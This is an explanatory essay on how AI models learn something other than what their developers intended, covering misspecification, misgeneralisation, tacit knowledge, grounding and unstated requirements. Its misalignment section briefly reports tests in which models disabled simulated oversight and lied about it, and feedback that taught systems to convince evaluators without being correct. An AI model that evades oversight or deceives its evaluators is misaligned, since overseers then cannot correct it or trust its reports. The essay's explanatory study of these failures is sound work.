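# When AI models learn something other than what their developers meant

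## What does it mean for a model to learn something other than what was meant?

Modern AI models learn most of what they do from examples and feedback. A developer who wants a certain behaviour gives the model instructions, data and rewards that seem to specify it, and the model behaves well on the cases the developer tries. The model may still have learned something else, which becomes apparent only in a new case where it leads to different behaviour from what the developer wanted. This is one source of misalignment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms.

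When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 replies: "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked the model about a similar sum in many different wordings, twenty times each. Haiku answered "no" every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". A model that could not add would be unlikely to answer this way. Haiku seems to get the sum right but contradict the user out of a habit that would be useful if the user were wrong. The origin of the habit can only be inferred, because the researchers traced comparable failures to training data only in Tülu 3, a model whose developers have released the data.

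### Training, prompts and representations

A language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. The strength of each connection between units is called a weight. Text enters as numbers, each layer transforms them, and the last layer yields the next piece of text. When the output is wrong during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody specifies which patterns the network should look for; it learns them through these adjustments.

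Training has two main phases. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and a language model learns to predict how a text continues. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot about the world but is not yet an assistant, and it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. This phase usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and reinforcement learning, in which it receives a reward for desirable outputs and a penalty for others. The reward may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. "Fine-tuning" also refers more generally to further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, which a company may do to adapt a model to its own business.

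*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes an influential view that a model learns what it knows in pre-training, and that post-training mainly teaches it the format and style of its responses. If that is right, post-training could leave the model's knowledge intact but link it to the wrong response, as seems to have happened with Haiku's sums.

A prompt is the input a model receives when someone uses it, and it does not change the model's weights. Developers often put a fixed text, called the system prompt, before the user's input to describe how the model should behave. When Murray and colleagues added Anthropic's published system prompts to their tests of Claude models, failures became much rarer but did not disappear.

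A model's representations are the patterns of numerical activity between input and output that encode something about the input or the situation. At each layer, the activity at a given point in the text is a list of numbers, called a vector. Real models use thousands of numbers per vector, but suppose that a model uses three, and that "bicycle" produces (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), "unicycle" (0.8, 0.9, 0.0) and "giraffe" (0.1, 0.0, 0.9). The straight-line distance between bicycle and unicycle is about 0.17, and between bicycle and giraffe about 1.39. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) uses these three words to illustrate that a sound model would be expected to produce more similar activity for the two vehicles than for a vehicle and an animal. The information usually lies in the pattern across the numbers, so no single number has to stand for "has wheels". If a model's patterns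 group cases differently from the way people do, the text it writes won't show this until it meets a case where the two groupings lead to different outputs.

### From the wish to the booking

A developer's intention goes through several stages before it becomes a model's behaviour. Analytics India Magazine reported that researchers at the AI company DeepMind distinguished the ideal specification (what the developers want), the design specification (the blueprint) and the revealed specification (the behaviour). Dividing the process into more stages helps, because much of the intention can be lost between the blueprint and the behaviour.

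Suppose a firm wants an assistant to book trips for its staff. The developer means it to choose trips that a sensible traveller would be content with, at a reasonable price, with connections the traveller can make and no night spent in an airport to save twelve pounds. The developer also wants it to handle cases they have never thought about, such as an employee whose visa does not allow a change of planes in a certain country, but has no view on how it should do so. The developer's intention is therefore incomplete even before anyone tries to specify it.

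The developer writes, "Book the cheapest suitable flight." This instruction is part of the specification, which is everything used to convey the intention to the model, whether a prompt, a rulebook, a reward or a set of examples. Here the model has to infer almost all of the intention from the word "suitable". A specification gap is anything the developer relies on but the specification leaves out, such as the expectation that the traveller won't have to sleep on an airport floor.

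The firm next fine-tunes the assistant on two years of bookings from its London office, where people flew alone, on short routes, for a day or two. On those routes the cheapest flight was nearly always a direct one at a convenient hour. A model that has learned "take the lowest fare" and a model that has learned "take the trip the traveller would be content with" would both reproduce these bookings. This is called underspecification: several incompatible behaviours all satisfy the specification. A model can also learn something from the examples that nobody put there on purpose. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a causal account of one such case, a set of insecure computer programs that all seemed to be written by a malicious author. On that account, fine-tuning moves the model towards the malicious persona on every prompt,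 including prompts unrelated to programming. The shared trait need not be visible to a human reader. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes a search for training sets that look ordinary but change behaviour outside their own subject.

A reward can go wrong more directly. If the firm rewards the assistant for every pound saved against the average fare, a cheaper departure at five in the morning scores better than one at nine. The reward therefore favours the wrong answer to the question the London bookings left open.

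After training, the assistant's vectors for "low fare" and "good trip" may be as close together as those for bicycle and unicycle, since nothing in the London data distinguished the two ideas. Or the network may represent them separately, because its pre-training data described plenty of miserable cheap flights, and still choose by fare alone.

There is evidence that the latter kind of gap occurs. Laubrock studied six base models and their post-trained versions, all with published weights, and compared the information decodable from their internal activity with their answers. For statements with and without a negation, the activity separated true from false almost perfectly in every model, yet several base models gave answers that did not use this information. Post-training corrected those answers. When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training on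 average made their answers less sensitive to a difference that the internal activity captured well. Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about news texts to the fine-tuning data. The answers improved on newspaper and textbook material but were reversed on chat messages, so the model learned the wrong thing for chats from correct labels. The study is a single-author preprint and its German texts are not public, but anyone can rerun the part on negation.

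An employee now asks the assistant to book a trip to a conference, and she is bringing her baby. The assistant books the cheapest flight, which has two stops and a nine-hour overnight wait. If she had been flying alone from London to Frankfurt, the booking would have been fine, and nobody would have learned anything about the assistant from it.

People can also misread a model's behaviour. A developer who scrolls through five hundred cheap bookings without a complaint may conclude that the assistant knows what a suitable trip is. Under each booking, the assistant writes that it chose the itinerary with the traveller's comfort in mind, but it may have picked up that sentence from travel agents' letters, and the sentence may have nothing to do with how it chose. Checking takes effort, and Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely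 to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. If the firm uses the reviewers' approval as the reward in the next round of training, their misreading will affect what the assistant learns.

### Two ways to go wrong, and two that look similar

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates two routes to misalignment. Goal misspecification occurs when the objective a developer specifies is an imperfect proxy for the intended goal, which leads to unintended behaviour. In one experiment the report cites, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal in training that fits the training data but generalises incorrectly to new data. The standard example, from *Goal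 Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is a game-playing agent that learned to fetch a coin at the end of each level and kept running to the end after researchers moved the coin.

A rough way to tell the two failures apart is to ask how the bad behaviour would have scored by the developer's own measure. If the firm rewards savings alone, the overnight wait with the baby gets the top score, and the fault lies in the specification. If the firm instead rewards travellers' honest satisfaction but has trained the assistant only on short solo trips, the same booking would have scored very badly had anyone scored it, and the assistant has misgeneralised. The coin game is also a case of misgeneralisation, since the agent received its reward only for the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a model can misgeneralise even when its goal is perfectly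 specified, and that both failures can occur together. The distinction is less clear when the examples are themselves the specification, because ambiguous examples can be described either as a poor statement of the goal or as a good statement from which the model drew the wrong lesson. "Goal" may also be too strong a word for something like Haiku's habit of contradiction. In the wider sense, misgeneralisation is competent behaviour in new cases that follows a different rule from the intended one.

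The word "competent" excludes plain inability. If the assistant books an impossible connection because it cannot read a railway timetable, it has not learned the wrong idea of a good trip. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) requires that the model have the capabilities the intended goal demands in the new setting, and that its behaviour fit some other goal instead. The two problems also have different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this argument using an agent that plans with an internal model of its surroundings. Improving that model prevents many blunders, but if the agent's standard for a good outcome is wrong, the same improvement makes it pursue the wrong outcome more skilfully, just as a better search engine will help the travel assistant find the mother and baby a route with three stops.

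Disregard is harder to separate from misunderstanding. Say the employee writes "no overnight connections" and the assistant books one anyway. It may have taken "overnight" to mean a stay in a hotel, so that a wait in the terminal did not count. Or it may have understood the restriction as she meant it and booked the flight anyway because the fare was low. A clearer instruction would help only in the first case, where the assistant misunderstood her. In the second, the developer has to change what governs the assistant's choice.

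Bengio and colleagues report laboratory tests in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and made false statements about it when confronted. The false statements make it harder to argue that the models simply misunderstood what the oversight was for. But "at all costs" comes close to permitting this behavior, and a model that took the phrase literally was following a stated instruction over an unstated one.

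### How far behaviour can settle the matter

Observers know roughly what drives animals, and can work out from a dog's movements where it believes the food is. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that nobody has a comparable list of drives for language models. People can also notice when someone's actions contradict their words, but a model that only produces text has no actions to compare with its words. When it asserts two incompatible things, as Haiku does in its reply, it is unclear which to count as its belief. Haiku's consistent success under other wordings supports the view that it "knows" the sum more than the correct half of the reply does. An assistant that spends money does act, and its bookings are better evidence than its explanations.

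Even a long record of actions usually fits more than one concept. The London bookings fit "lowest fare", "direct flight", "same airline as last time" and "what the traveller would like". A developer can rule out some of these by testing cases where they would lead to different bookings, but each test leaves other concepts that predict the same booking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) ranks the evidence by strength. Varying the details of a behavioural test narrows down the explanations but gives only indirect evidence. Finding the relevant distinction in the model's internal activity is better, and the strongest evidence comes from changing that activity and seeing the behaviour change.

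Internal evidence also has weaknesses. Reis and La Cava warn that researchers may find a tidy representation that has little to do with how the model performs a task. Many developers of leading models also do not give outsiders the access needed to study the models' internals. Behavioural evidence therefore dominates for every capability that *Agentic Large Language Models* reviews, and other kinds of evidence are mostly absent for models that act as agents, such as the travel assistant.

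## Why can people leave so much unsaid to one another, and can they do so with a model?

If the employee with the baby had asked a colleague to book her flight, she would not have had to rule out overnight waits. The colleague has travelled through airports with luggage, has met the baby, and would have to face the employee at work after booking a bad flight. Much of what the colleague would rely on is tacit knowledge, which people use but do not, or cannot, put into words. Philosophers and sociologists studied it long before language models existed, while linguists and psychologists worked out how people converse without stating it.

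### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell," which is the best-known statement of the idea. A person can pick out a friend's face in a crowd of thousands without being able to say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi described the rule by which a cyclist stays upright. The rider steers into the fall, and for a given angle of imbalance, the sharpness of the curve is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning it from a book doesn't teach a beginner to ride.

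In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge by why they stay tacit. The first, relational knowledge, is what people could put into words but haven't, because they keep it secret, take it for granted or don't realise that the other person lacks it. In the 1970s Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None managed it from written descriptions alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had a working one. A model can learn relational knowledge from text once somebody writes it down, and models have learned a great deal of it from forums where travellers explain what guidebooks leave out. They are less likely to learn what is peculiar to one firm, such as a finance department's rule against receipts in foreign currencies that everyone in the office knows and no document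 mentions.

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, and cycling is the standard example. Collins thought human physiology was the obstacle, since people can't apply Polanyi's rule for balancing fast enough to stay up, but a machine might. The written rule could therefore help a machine even though it is of little use to a rider. An AI travel assistant has never been tired and has only read what people write after a night on an airport floor, but that is probably enough to predict that a mother with a baby would hate spending the night there.

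Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. A cyclist in traffic needs balance, but also has to know who gives way to whom and what a driver's glance means, and these conventions differ from city to city. Collins argued that people acquire such knowledge only by taking part in the society, and that nobody knew how to build a machine that could. This now looks too pessimistic, because language models have absorbed many conventions from writing alone, including how to turn down an invitation without giving offence and what belongs in a letter of condolence. But writing records some conventions better than others, and a model's training data stop at a certain date. What counts as a reasonable hotel at the firm may have changed last month, after a round of redundancies, without anyone announcing it.

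### How conversation copes with the unsaid

In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners work out what speakers leave unsaid. He proposed that people in a conversation assume each other to follow a cooperative principle, contributing what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. His maxims under this principle are that speakers should give enough information but not too much, say only what they have grounds to believe, be relevant and be clear.

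In one of Grice's examples, a driver says that she is out of petrol and a passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." He only tells her where the garage is, but she assumes that he is cooperating, and his reply would not help her if he thought the garage was shut or had no petrol. He can expect her to reason this way and does nothing to prevent it, so she takes him to mean that she can probably buy petrol there. Grice called this kind of unstated meaning a conversational implicature. The speaker can cancel it without contradicting himself by adding "but it may be closed". The inference also depends on facts that neither of them mentions, such as that garages sell petrol.

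Understanding the employee's "no overnight connections" takes the same kind of reasoning. A reader who asks why a mother would write this will count a night in the terminal as an overnight connection, however the airline industry defines "overnight."

Listeners sometimes draw the wrong inference, so conversation also needs a way to catch mistakes. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described one in 1991, and *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises their account. Common ground is what the parties know or assume and take each other to know or assume, and grounding is adding to it. One person presents something, and the other accepts it or signals a problem. If a colleague says "I'll put you on the one o'clock", the employee can accept by nodding or starting to discuss the hotel, or can ask "The direct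 one?" The flight enters their common ground once both have enough evidence, for their present purpose, that they have understood each other. A mistake about a flight may matter more than one about a lunch order, so they will check the flight more carefully.

Clark and Brennan also proposed that people in a conversation minimise their joint effort. Making a rough request and correcting it if the listener looks lost often takes less effort than composing one that nobody could misread. People can leave so much unsaid partly because they share a background, and partly because they usually find out quickly when the listener is missing some of it.

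Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer showed in the 1960s how common ground saves effort. They had pairs of people talk about odd figures without ready names. The pairs began with long descriptions, but as the same figures came up again, they settled on references they both understood and used fewer and fewer words. In later work that Poelitz and colleagues review, Susan Fussell and Krauss found that speakers often had partly wrong beliefs about what their partners knew, but still began with minimal descriptions and relied on feedback to correct misunderstandings.

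### A colleague and a model

A colleague at the next desk shares the employee's situation, whereas the travel assistant gets only what she types and the documents the firm has connected to it. Research on people suggests that sharing a situation helps. In experiments on bicycle repair that Poelitz and colleagues cite, pairs in the same place finished about 25% faster than pairs working remotely, and a video link alone did not make up the difference. Seeing the work was often more useful than seeing the partner's face. The colleague also remembers last year's missed connection in Madrid, but a model generally starts each conversation without such a history unless the product stores notes from earlier ones and supplies them.

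A confused colleague looks puzzled before they can put a question into words. A model that has misread a request can return a booking as fluent as a correct one, and it doesn't see the employee frown at the screen. She has to type her objection, and she may not bother. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie in which people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed they were talking to an AI rather than a person. A colleague also has a stake in the outcome, because they will face complaints for months if the booking strands a mother and baby in an airport.

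Models also have some advantages. Both sides can reread a written exchange, and a model doesn't get annoyed when someone keeps asking the same thing. Models don't always take language literally, either. *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether models recognised the historical events behind allegorical stories. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 26% correct interpretations to 73% under the right conditions, when it had information such as who had written the story and who was reading it. The model could evidently infer unstated meaning once it had some of the background that a human reader might bring.

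### How often models ask or check

Grounding is visible in transcripts, so researchers can count it. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 100 human conversations from each of three settings: emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the conversation up to each of the expert's turns and had it write the next message. They compared how often the model and the human expert asked a clarifying question, asked a follow-up question or acknowledged what the other person said. The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain one of these acts. In one lesson, a student said she was the leader of her class, like a president or mayor. The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?", while the model congratulated her on a big responsibility.

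The people also rarely asked clarifying questions. Teachers did so in 3.8% of their messages and the model in 0.6%. In emotional support, the human supporters did so in 3.1% and the model never did. Timing matters as much as frequency, since a partner who asks about everything is exhausting. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to ask more, the share of its emotional support messages with follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42%, well above the human rate of 28%. But the questions still often came where the human supporter had not asked one.

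*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), a second study with the same first author, analysed logs of people talking to OpenAI's models through two services, along with dialogues in which a human played the assistant. Its abstract reports that models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification. The humans in that comparison were the models' own users, who clarified in 6% of turns, against the models' 2%. Humans who played the assistant also clarified in only 2% of turns, so the threefold difference is weak evidence that models ask less than a person in the same role would.

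Other differences in the logs are harder to explain away, although the tasks were not identical. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants, which breaks Grice's maxim against saying too much. A long answer that covers several readings of a request can replace a question, but the user then has to find the right part. Users repaired or rephrased their requests in about 23% of their turns with models and 7% with human assistants. In one of the services, 12% of opening messages were corrections or restatements of this kind, but a message that followed one had a 30% chance of being another.

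Shaikh and colleagues used these logs to build RIFTS, a test of 1,740 real opening requests. About a quarter need no question. For the rest, such as "I need to remove a heart" or "What causes tailbone pain?", a good assistant would ask something. The models tested, which dated from 2024 and early 2025, averaged 23%. They handled 96% of the clear requests correctly but asked the appropriate kind of question in only 2% of the other cases. A model that never asked anything would score about 25%, so the low average mostly reflects the models' habit of not asking. The researchers chose the requests with a program that predicts when users will run into trouble. Its predictions were only modestly better than chance, so some of the requests counted as needing a question may not have needed one.

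### Building common ground, and noticing it

Counting questions does not show whether two partners have come to understand each other. Poelitz and colleagues therefore revived the method of the older human experiments. They paired each of 40 people with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to solve puzzles. The helper saw a pattern of four tiles and had to instruct the worker, who had 24 tiles to choose from. The person was the helper in half the pairs, and the model was the helper in the other half. In half the pairs, the helper also received pictures of the worker's progress. After a practice round, each pair solved four puzzles that used the same four tiles in different arrangements, which gave them ample opportunity to develop a shorthand.

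Pairs with a shared view completed significantly more puzzles correctly, as human pairs had in earlier research. But accuracy didn't improve from one puzzle to the next, with or without the shared view. Human pairs talk and check more when they lose the shared view, whereas the person-model pairs made fewer clarifications and repairs without it. When one worker without a shared view asked, "is that right?", the model replied that it couldn't see the worker's progress and went straight on to the next tile. In another pair, the person had the model place a striped tile and then rotate it by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the model placed the same tile unrotated, and the person had to correct it again.

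Most of the adaptation came from the people. GPT-4.1 kept repeating phrases like "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", where a person would soon write "the checkerboard". The model also referred to tiles by the identification numbers it needed to move them, and some people adopted these in instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". This was a shared convention of a sort, and it saved typing, but the people had to look up or remember the numbers. The study had only ten people in each combination of role and view, and no human pairs doing the same task by text. Poelitz and colleagues caution that other models or interfaces could produce different results.

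Common ground also requires each party to recognise what the other knows. Ahuja and colleagues tested this with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a game based on *Dixit*. A player gives a clue to a picture and scores only if some, but not all, of the other players guess the picture. The models' clues were usually too obvious. GPT-5's clue for a picture of a many-headed dragon was "Too many heads of department". All the other players identified the picture in about 59% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rounds and 75% of GPT-5's.

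The researchers then gave two of the players the same set of stories, which the others had not seen. When the stronger models knew which player shared the stories, they gave 30 to 50% fewer obvious clues. When they weren't told, they could in principle have worked it out from earlier rounds, but they rarely did. GPT-5's use of the stories fell from 93% of its clues to 20%. Gemini still used them in 83%, yet only 5% of the time did its written reasoning show awareness that another player knew them. It apparently used the stories just because it had been given them. All the players were models, so the experiment does not show how people would have done or how a model would do with a human partner.

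People and models might also agree without any communication because they start from similar assumptions. In *TUX*, Li, Min and colleagues (2026) asked 241 people to place items on a line between two opposites, for example a beach between "calm" and "crowded". Two hundred simulated characters, each a language model with an invented biography, did the same. On average, people's placements were about 33% of the line's length away from those of the character closest to them in personality, and about 35% away from those of the characters in general (similarity scores of 0.667 and 0.651, calculated as one minus the average distance).

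The difference is statistically reliable but small. Two players who placed their markers at random, with every point equally likely, would also be a third of the line apart on average. People and models had slightly different tasks, since the people guessed where a like-minded person would put the item and the characters answered for themselves. The main analysis used a fairly small open model, Qwen3-14B, and larger models may do better. But on this evidence, a biography and a personality profile supply very little of what a friend would know about someone's judgement.

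### What people expect of a model

People use their own background knowledge to judge how much they can leave to a partner. Someone who can solve a college physics problem can presumably do elementary arithmetic, so most people would hand over the arithmetic without checking. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied whether such inferences hold for language models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then estimated again after seeing how it had answered a different question. The study collected 18,972 judgements covering 79 kinds of task. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates, but where they did, a program could partly predict the change from the text of the questions.

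Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a more capable model can serve people worse. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model fail at everything but arithmetic will give it only arithmetic, so it will make no mistakes. But if she sees the second succeed at multivariable calculus, the hardest of the three subjects, she may well trust it with all of them. If she then asks equal numbers of questions in each, it will get a third of them wrong.

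In Vafa and colleagues' data, larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes had minor consequences. When mistakes had serious consequences, the trend reversed, because a short interaction left people overconfident about the largest models, such as GPT-4. Those models are now old, and the participants were judging isolated answers rather than working with an assistant of their own. But the problem has outlasted GPT-4. The researchers mention that people may expect a model that gets a simple addition right to also get a similarly worded one right. That expectation fails with the more recent Claude Haiku 4.5, whose replies about sums depended on the wording.

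A developer makes the same kind of inference after reading some good bookings. If a human agent had found a comfortable route through a snowstorm, the developer could reasonably say nothing to that agent about babies.

### Is the asymmetry permanent?

Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that communication between people and language models is structurally asymmetric. He relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom an assertion is a commitment that others can challenge and hold the speaker to. Fenoglio gives three conditions: only humans enforce standards of correctness, only humans are accountable for what follows, and a model's output has practical standing only if people take it up. When the travel assistant writes that an itinerary is comfortable, the employee decides whether that is true, and she or the firm answers for the booking. He thinks better models would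 not change this, though their fluency would make it easier to forget. He leaves open whether AI systems could acquire such standing under future institutions.

Much of the evidence above also fits a more ordinary explanation, that models ground badly because of how developers train them and what the interface lets them see. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, first to imitate example dialogues and then to produce the responses favoured in a set of preference data. More imitation training didn't measurably change how well the model's grounding matched that of people, but more preference training made the match worse. In the preference data, questions appeared in 13.8% of the favoured responses and 18.4% of the rejected ones. Interfaces matter too, as the shared view in the tile puzzle showed. Poelitz and colleagues mention one product, Microsoft's Copilot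 Researcher, that already responds to an initial request with clarifying questions. Developers can also train models to ask such questions, as a later section discusses.

Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that the architecture is at fault, because language models hold no stable representation of common ground. He thinks a reliable assistant would need an explicit one, built with conventional software or symbolic AI, but he offers no experiments. The model that forgot to rotate the tile shows the sort of failure he has in mind, although a better memory might fix it without a new architecture.

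Fenoglio's claim is compatible with all of this because it concerns who can be held to a statement, not how often misunderstandings occur. A model that asked every question a good colleague would ask still could not be held responsible for the booking. So his argument cannot explain why preference training made one model worse at grounding, or predict whether the next model will ask about the baby. The training and interface evidence is more useful for those questions. A model's lack of a stake still matters in practice, because a colleague asks about the baby partly to avoid the trouble a bad booking would cause them. A model has no such reason to ask unless its training supplies a substitute, and the preference data that Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues examined favoured answers without questions.

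## What does a model do with requirements that nobody stated?

When a model's instructions leave something out and the model doesn't ask about it, the model falls back on a default. If the firm's prompt doesn't mention visas, the travel assistant will either bring them up or leave them out, and the developer may never have considered which it should do. The developer is relying on the model's default to match what they would have wanted, and to keep matching it.

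### How often models guess right

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often language models meet unstated requirements in three jobs that companies give them: advising travellers, writing product descriptions and explaining computer code. For each job they listed 20 plausible requirements. The travel list includes pointing out visa rules and warning about weather that could spoil an activity. Some requirements came from prompts already in use. OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed others, by listing ways an assistant might fail or by criticising the replies of smaller models, and human reviewers picked the important ones.

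Each test prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements. The researchers varied which ten, so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. A short program or a second language model then checked the replies against all 20 requirements. A person reviewed 1,095 of these verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them.

Leaving a requirement unstated lowered the rate at which replies met it by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% at worst. Yet in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The average therefore combines requirements that models meet almost every time with others that they often miss.

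Models guessed 70.7% of unstated format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of conditional ones, which apply only to some requests. Yang and colleagues think that post-training teaches models common format preferences because they suit nearly every task. A conditional requirement, such as reminding a traveller to get a visa, is harder because the model has to recognise that the particular trip needs one. The format figure is based on only five requirements, and the conditional figure is probably too high because the checkers counted a requirement as met whenever it did not apply.

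The existing prompts were poorly matched to this pattern. Models guessed 65.2% of the requirements taken from those prompts, so developers had often written down what the model would have done anyway. Only 14.3% of those requirements were conditional, compared with 40% of the full list.

### Do newer models guess better?

The main experiment used GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 from 2024 and o3-mini from early 2025. Yang and colleagues repeated it on health advice and lesson planning, where models guessed only 25.1% of unstated requirements. They report that the results also held for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer reasoning model.

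Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 later models as agents on a simulated phone or computer. A user might ask an agent to "delete old documents to free up space" and expect it to spare active projects and files without a backup. The agent could identify those files by exploring the device before it acted. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every hidden requirement in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. That figure can't be compared with the 41.1% above, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed. They also work for Labelbox, which sells data to AI developers. Still, the ordinary GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored below the older GPT-5, so newer versions were not always better at inferring unstated requirements.

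Agents that search the web and write long reports still struggle with unstated requirements. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found that these agents' reports often covered less of what the user needed when the request lacked one key detail. Leaving out a preference had less effect. Citation accuracy did not fall significantly, so a user who checks the references may find nothing wrong with a report that answers a somewhat different question.

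A developer could look for missing requirements by running the same prompt many times and checking whether the answers disagree. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tried this with incomplete programming tasks. Answers were 2.79 times as inconsistent as on the original tasks, but on many tasks the models' answers consistently followed a single interpretation. A developer who saw 25 matching programs would have no hint that the description was incomplete.

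### What changes when the model is replaced

When one model correctly guesses an unstated requirement, another model or a later version may not. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Most updates left behaviour stable or improved it, but accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between May and August 2024, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to make product descriptions easy to skim without being asked. The researchers attribute this pattern to updates improving instruction-following, which protects stated requirements, while the models' default behaviour shifts.

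Suppose the firm's prompt says only, "Suggest an itinerary for this trip within the employee's budget." The developer also relies on four requirements that the prompt leaves out. The firm tries 100 requests on the old model and then on its replacement, with these invented results:

| Unstated requirement | Requests it applies to | Old model meets it | New model meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open with a short summary | 100 | 99 | 100 |
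| Mention a visa the traveller needs | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| Warn about disruptive weather | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Avoid overnight waits with a small child | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The old model meets a requirement 124 times out of 135 in total, and the new one 121 times. A developer who looks only at the total will see little change, although visa reminders have halved. If the checker also counts the 80 trips that need no visa as successes, the visa score falls only from 98% to 89%.

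Reading a few replies may not reveal the problem either. To calculate how many a developer must read, Yang and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the requirement applies, that the model violates it when it applies, and that the developer notices the violation. The product, *p*, is the chance of finding a violation in one reply. The chance of finding none in *N* independent replies is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so a 95% chance of finding at least one requires *N* to be at least log(0.05) / log(1 − *p*).

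A missing sentence is easy to overlook, so the developer might notice only half of all violations. In that case, *p* for the new model's visa reminders is 0.20 × 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.055, and the developer needs to read 53 replies. For the overnight wait with a child, *p* is 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.005, and the number rises to 598, so the developer who felt reassured after scrolling through five hundred bookings would have stopped too early.

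Replacing a model can also go smoothly. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes moving a question-answering prompt from Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved the prompt. But the comparison used overall performance measures, which can hide a change in one requirement, as the total in the table does. Yang and colleagues recommend testing the full list of requirements, including those the prompt does not state, whenever the model changes.

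### Why stating everything also fails

Developers can put the whole list of requirements in the prompt, but models may then meet them less reliably. When Yang and colleagues stated one requirement at a time, the models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 in the same prompt, accuracy fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3. Adding a requirement may help the model meet it but make the model more likely to neglect another.

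Some requirements conflict. An explanation that a beginner can follow has less room for error handling and software libraries, and 11.4% of the pairs of requirements interfered with each other in this way. Accuracy also fell on requirements that had no obvious conflict with the others. On the travel list, for example, Llama 3.3's accuracy on mentioning the available transport fell by 63.9% in the long prompts.

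The researchers then tried two ways of improving the long prompts for Llama 3.3. The first gave an automatic prompt-rewriting program a score for each requirement, whether stated or not, and improved accuracy by 5.8%. The second searched for the best subset of requirements to state and left the rest to the model's defaults. It improved accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by 41 to 45%. The average gain was 4.8%, but it varied widely between jobs. Accuracy on product descriptions rose from 83.5% to more than 91%, while accuracy on travel advice rose only from 80.3% to about 81%.

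Part of the first method's advantage came from a larger budget. Given the same budget for the code explanations, the ordinary rewriting program came within 0.2% of the version with separate scores, though it took 2.8 times as long. Both new methods start from a list of requirements and a way to check each one, so they can't help with a requirement that nobody has thought of.

More detail can help a great deal when it supplies the missing requirements that matter. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026), 72 people wrote and revised programs with a language model. Lightly structuring the specification reduced failures on hidden tests by only 8.7%. Requiring participants to spell out constraints, unusual cases, forbidden behaviour and error handling reduced failures by 47.2% and unsupported assumptions in the programs by 59.5%. These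 participants were specifying one program at a time, whereas a travel prompt has to serve every trip, and much of a long list will be irrelevant to any one trip. Writing the detailed version may also have made people notice cases they would have missed.

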